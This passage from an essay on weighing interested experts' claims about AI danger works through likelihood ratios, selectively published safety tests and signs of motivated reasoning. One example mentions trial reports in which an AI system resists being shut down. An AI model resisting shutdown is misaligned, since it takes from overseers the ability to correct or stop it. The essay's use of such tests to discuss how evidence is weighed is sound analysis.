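in favour of safety. Now suppose an interest in reassuring people raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.8. The ratio becomes

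0.95 / 0.8 = 1.19.

Her reassurance is now only slight evidence of safety, because she would probably have given it in either case. But the likelihood ratio is still above 1, so a listener would be wrong to treat it as evidence of danger.

The same calculation applies to an expert who gains from alarm. If she says "dangerous" with probability 0.95 when AI is dangerous and 0.8 when it is safe, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger is again 1.19. The table shows how each kind of expert's statement should change a listener's estimate of danger from a starting point of 20 per cent, if the expert must say either "safe" or "dangerous".

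| Expert | Says "safe" if AI is safe | Says "safe" if AI is dangerous | Listener's estimate of danger after "safe" | After "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.90 | 0.30 | 8% | 64% |
| Gains from reassurance | 0.95 | 0.80 | 17% | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.20 | 0.05 | 6% | 23% |

An expert's statement is more informative when it goes against her interest than when it serves it. However, a warning from the expert who gains from reassurance moves the listener less than a warning from the one with no stake. An admission against interest is the best testimony only if the interest suppresses false warnings more than real ones, though people often assume that such an admission is always best. If the expert who gains from reassurance gave false warnings 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, her warning would raise the listener's confidence that the danger is real to 83 per cent.

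These sums are the same whether the expert is lying or sincere. A sincere expert whose judgement is biased towards reassurance is as uninformative as a liar who offers it equally often. Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, therefore helps a listener only if their main worry was insincerity.

Adding more experts with a stake helps less than it seems to. If each one's reassurance has a ratio of 1.19 and their errors are independent, it takes between six and seven of them to equal one expert with no stake. Colleagues who share an employer and talk every day do not make independent errors, so even a hundred of them might not equal that one expert.

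Reassurance from an expert with a stake in the outcome is evidence of danger only if she is more likely to give it when things are going badly. Suppose a company issues a reassuring statement 30 per cent of the time when its systems are safe and 60 per cent of the time when they are not, because journalists call more often when there are problems. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is then one half, so the statement is evidence of danger. But a critic who draws this conclusion about a real company needs evidence that it behaves this way, not just evidence that it makes money.

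### Arguments that anyone can check

A listener who can check an argument doesn't need to trust the person who makes it. Bulver's father may have made his claim about triangles because he enjoyed contradicting his wife, but anyone with a ruler can test it. Similarly, if a company publishes a test of whether an AI system obeys shutdown instructions, and outsiders run it and get the same result as the company, the company's profit motive is no reason to discount that result.

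Interest can still affect which arguments and results reach the listener. Imagine a test that a safe system passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time. A pass on a single test announced in advance has a likelihood ratio of 3. But suppose the company ran five independent tests and would have published one pass and kept quiet about the rest. A safe system would almost certainly pass at least one of the five. An unsafe one would do so with probability

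1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83,

so the published pass has a ratio of only 1.2, about the same as the interested expert's word. Every statement the company made about that test could be true. An advocate who collects only the alarming results has the same effect in the other direction. The remedy is to ask how many tests there were, or to have someone else choose them.

Most people can't check technical work themselves, but they can find out whether a capable opponent has looked for flaws in it. If a researcher who wants to refute a safety argument has spent months trying and failed, that is some evidence for the argument, and people can use it without deciding whose motives are purer.

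### Groups and individuals

Studies of motivated reasoning usually report an average for a group, which tells us little about any one member. An average distortion of 5 percentage points could mean that everyone's estimate is off by 5 points, or that a quarter of people are off by 20 and the rest are not off. Some members may be biased in the opposite direction, as a few people were in the shock and loss experiments.

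Even a clear difference between groups doesn't show which individuals were influenced by a motive. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers at AI companies think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, compared with 40 of 100 otherwise similar researchers elsewhere. If working at a company never makes anyone more worried, then 20 of the 60 hold that opinion because of their job, and the other 40 would hold it anywhere. A critic who told each of the 60 "you only think that because you work there" would be wrong two times out of three, and couldn't tell from these figures when he was right.

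These figures still give a company researcher who thinks the risk is negligible some reason to reconsider. They imply a roughly one in three chance that her job explains her opinion, which is similar to the more favourable version of the pet therapy case. The chance that her job has misled her is lower, because it could also have changed her mind by teaching her something. The figures don't give anyone else grounds to call her biased.

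A listener who knows only that an expert works for an AI company has to average across company experts. Suppose interest sways half of them in the way described above and leaves the other half unaffected. An expert picked at random from this group will say "safe" with probability 0.925 if AI is safe and 0.55 if it is not, a ratio of about 1.7. If the listener learns which kind of expert this is, the ratio becomes 3 for an unaffected expert or 1.19 for a swayed one. The listener should therefore replace the group figure with information about the individual as it becomes available.

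### Signs that a person believes something for comfort

The strongest sign that a motive is shaping a belief is that the belief changes when the stakes change and the evidence does not. A man who thinks AI poses little danger might buy shares in an AI company, read nothing new, and lower his estimate of the danger further. Such a change can reveal even a motive that works like a prior, which would otherwise be indistinguishable from an ordinary prior.

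When someone lowers his estimate of AI risk after buying shares in an AI company, that single change is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. If his estimates usually vary by a few points from week to week, a fall of a few points could be ordinary variation. He may also have learned something from news about the company that he noticed without thinking of it as research. The change doesn't show which estimate was distorted, since he might have been too pessimistic before he bought the shares. Many people's stakes in AI, such as their interest in staying alive, never change, so there is no before and after to compare.

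Another sign of motivated reasoning is applying uneven standards to matched evidence. For instance, a woman might read two reports that used the same method on two similar AI systems. She complains that 20 trials are too few when the system resists being shut down, but accepts 20 trials when it complies. A strong prior could also produce this pattern, as it could produce distrust of an expert's warning.

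Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, tries to separate the effect of motive from that of prior belief by looking at weak evidence as well as strong. In four studies, people doubted good information that challenged beliefs they preferred, and they were also willing to count anecdotes or the opinion of a single non-expert as evidence when these supported what they wanted to believe. Prior belief explains the second result less easily, because a story about one helpful chatbot is very weak evidence about AI in general, however confident the listener already is that AI is helpful. But prior belief can still play some part, because it also affects which sources people find credible. The evidence of motive would be stronger if people wanted something to be true but had no firm opinion about it beforehand.

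People who want to protect a belief may also avoid relevant information that is easy to get, but people avoid information for other reasons too. Suppose someone follows AI news every day but has never opened a ten-minute summary of the case that AI is dangerous, even though several friends have sent it to her. She may be protecting a comforting belief, or she may expect the summary to be poor or have read something similar before. She may also already think catastrophe is likely and find it frightening to read about. Since she can do almost nothing about the danger, skipping the summary may even be a sensible use of her time. Avoidance is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning when the information could change a decision she is about to make, such as whether to take a job at an AI company.

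Several signs of a motive can be little better as evidence than one, because they may share another cause. Suppose that 90 per cent of comfort-seekers apply uneven standards and 90 per cent avoid opposing arguments, compared with 30 per cent of other people for each sign. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a motive. If the signs were independent within each group, seeing both would give a ratio of 9. But a strong prior can make a person both suspicious of surprising results and uninterested in reading more of them. In the extreme case, the people who show one sign are exactly those who show the other, and seeing both still gives a ratio of only 3. A change in belief after a change in stakes adds more evidence, because a strong prior doesn't explain it.

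All of these signs apply equally to alarm. A campaigner might raise her estimate of the risk after taking a job that depends on the danger, accept a frightening anecdote that she would have dismissed if it had been reassuring, or never read a serious critic. Similar innocent explanations apply to her too.

### Applying the tests to oneself

People can check themselves for some of these signs more easily than others can, because they know what they were hoping for when they read something. But they can't simply ask themselves whether they are biased, because Kunda's illusion of objectivity would hide the bias. A written record is better. Someone about to join or leave an AI company could write down her estimate of the risk and her reasons the day before she accepts the offer or resigns, then do so again a month later without looking at the original. If her estimate has changed, she can check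 whether new evidence accounts for it.

She could check her standards by asking a friend to black out the results of several studies, then judging the methods without knowing which side each study favours. If that is too much trouble, she can imagine that a study had found the opposite and ask whether she would raise the same objection. This test is weaker, because she knows the real result and can easily persuade herself that she would have been fair. She could check for avoidance by asking someone who disagrees with her to choose an article, then noting how long she puts off reading it.

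Her attitude to bias may also be some evidence of whether she is biased. Jettinghoff found that many people approve of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence what they believe about facts. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. But in two further experiments, even participants who valued being unbiased were selective about when they counted anecdotes as evidence once they had a moral motive. People on both sides of the argument about AI tend to think that lives depend on it, either because AI might end them or because its medical uses might save them, so a commitment to objectivity may protect them least on this subject.

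She should not use the disputed belief to explain away whatever she finds. Saying "I avoid those articles because the risk really is tiny" has the same flaw as the pet therapy participant's claim that she must have been in the lucky half. She should also test beliefs that she would be sorry to lose. A frightened person who examines only her fears, hoping to find that they are irrational, is letting her wish for comfort decide which beliefs she tests.
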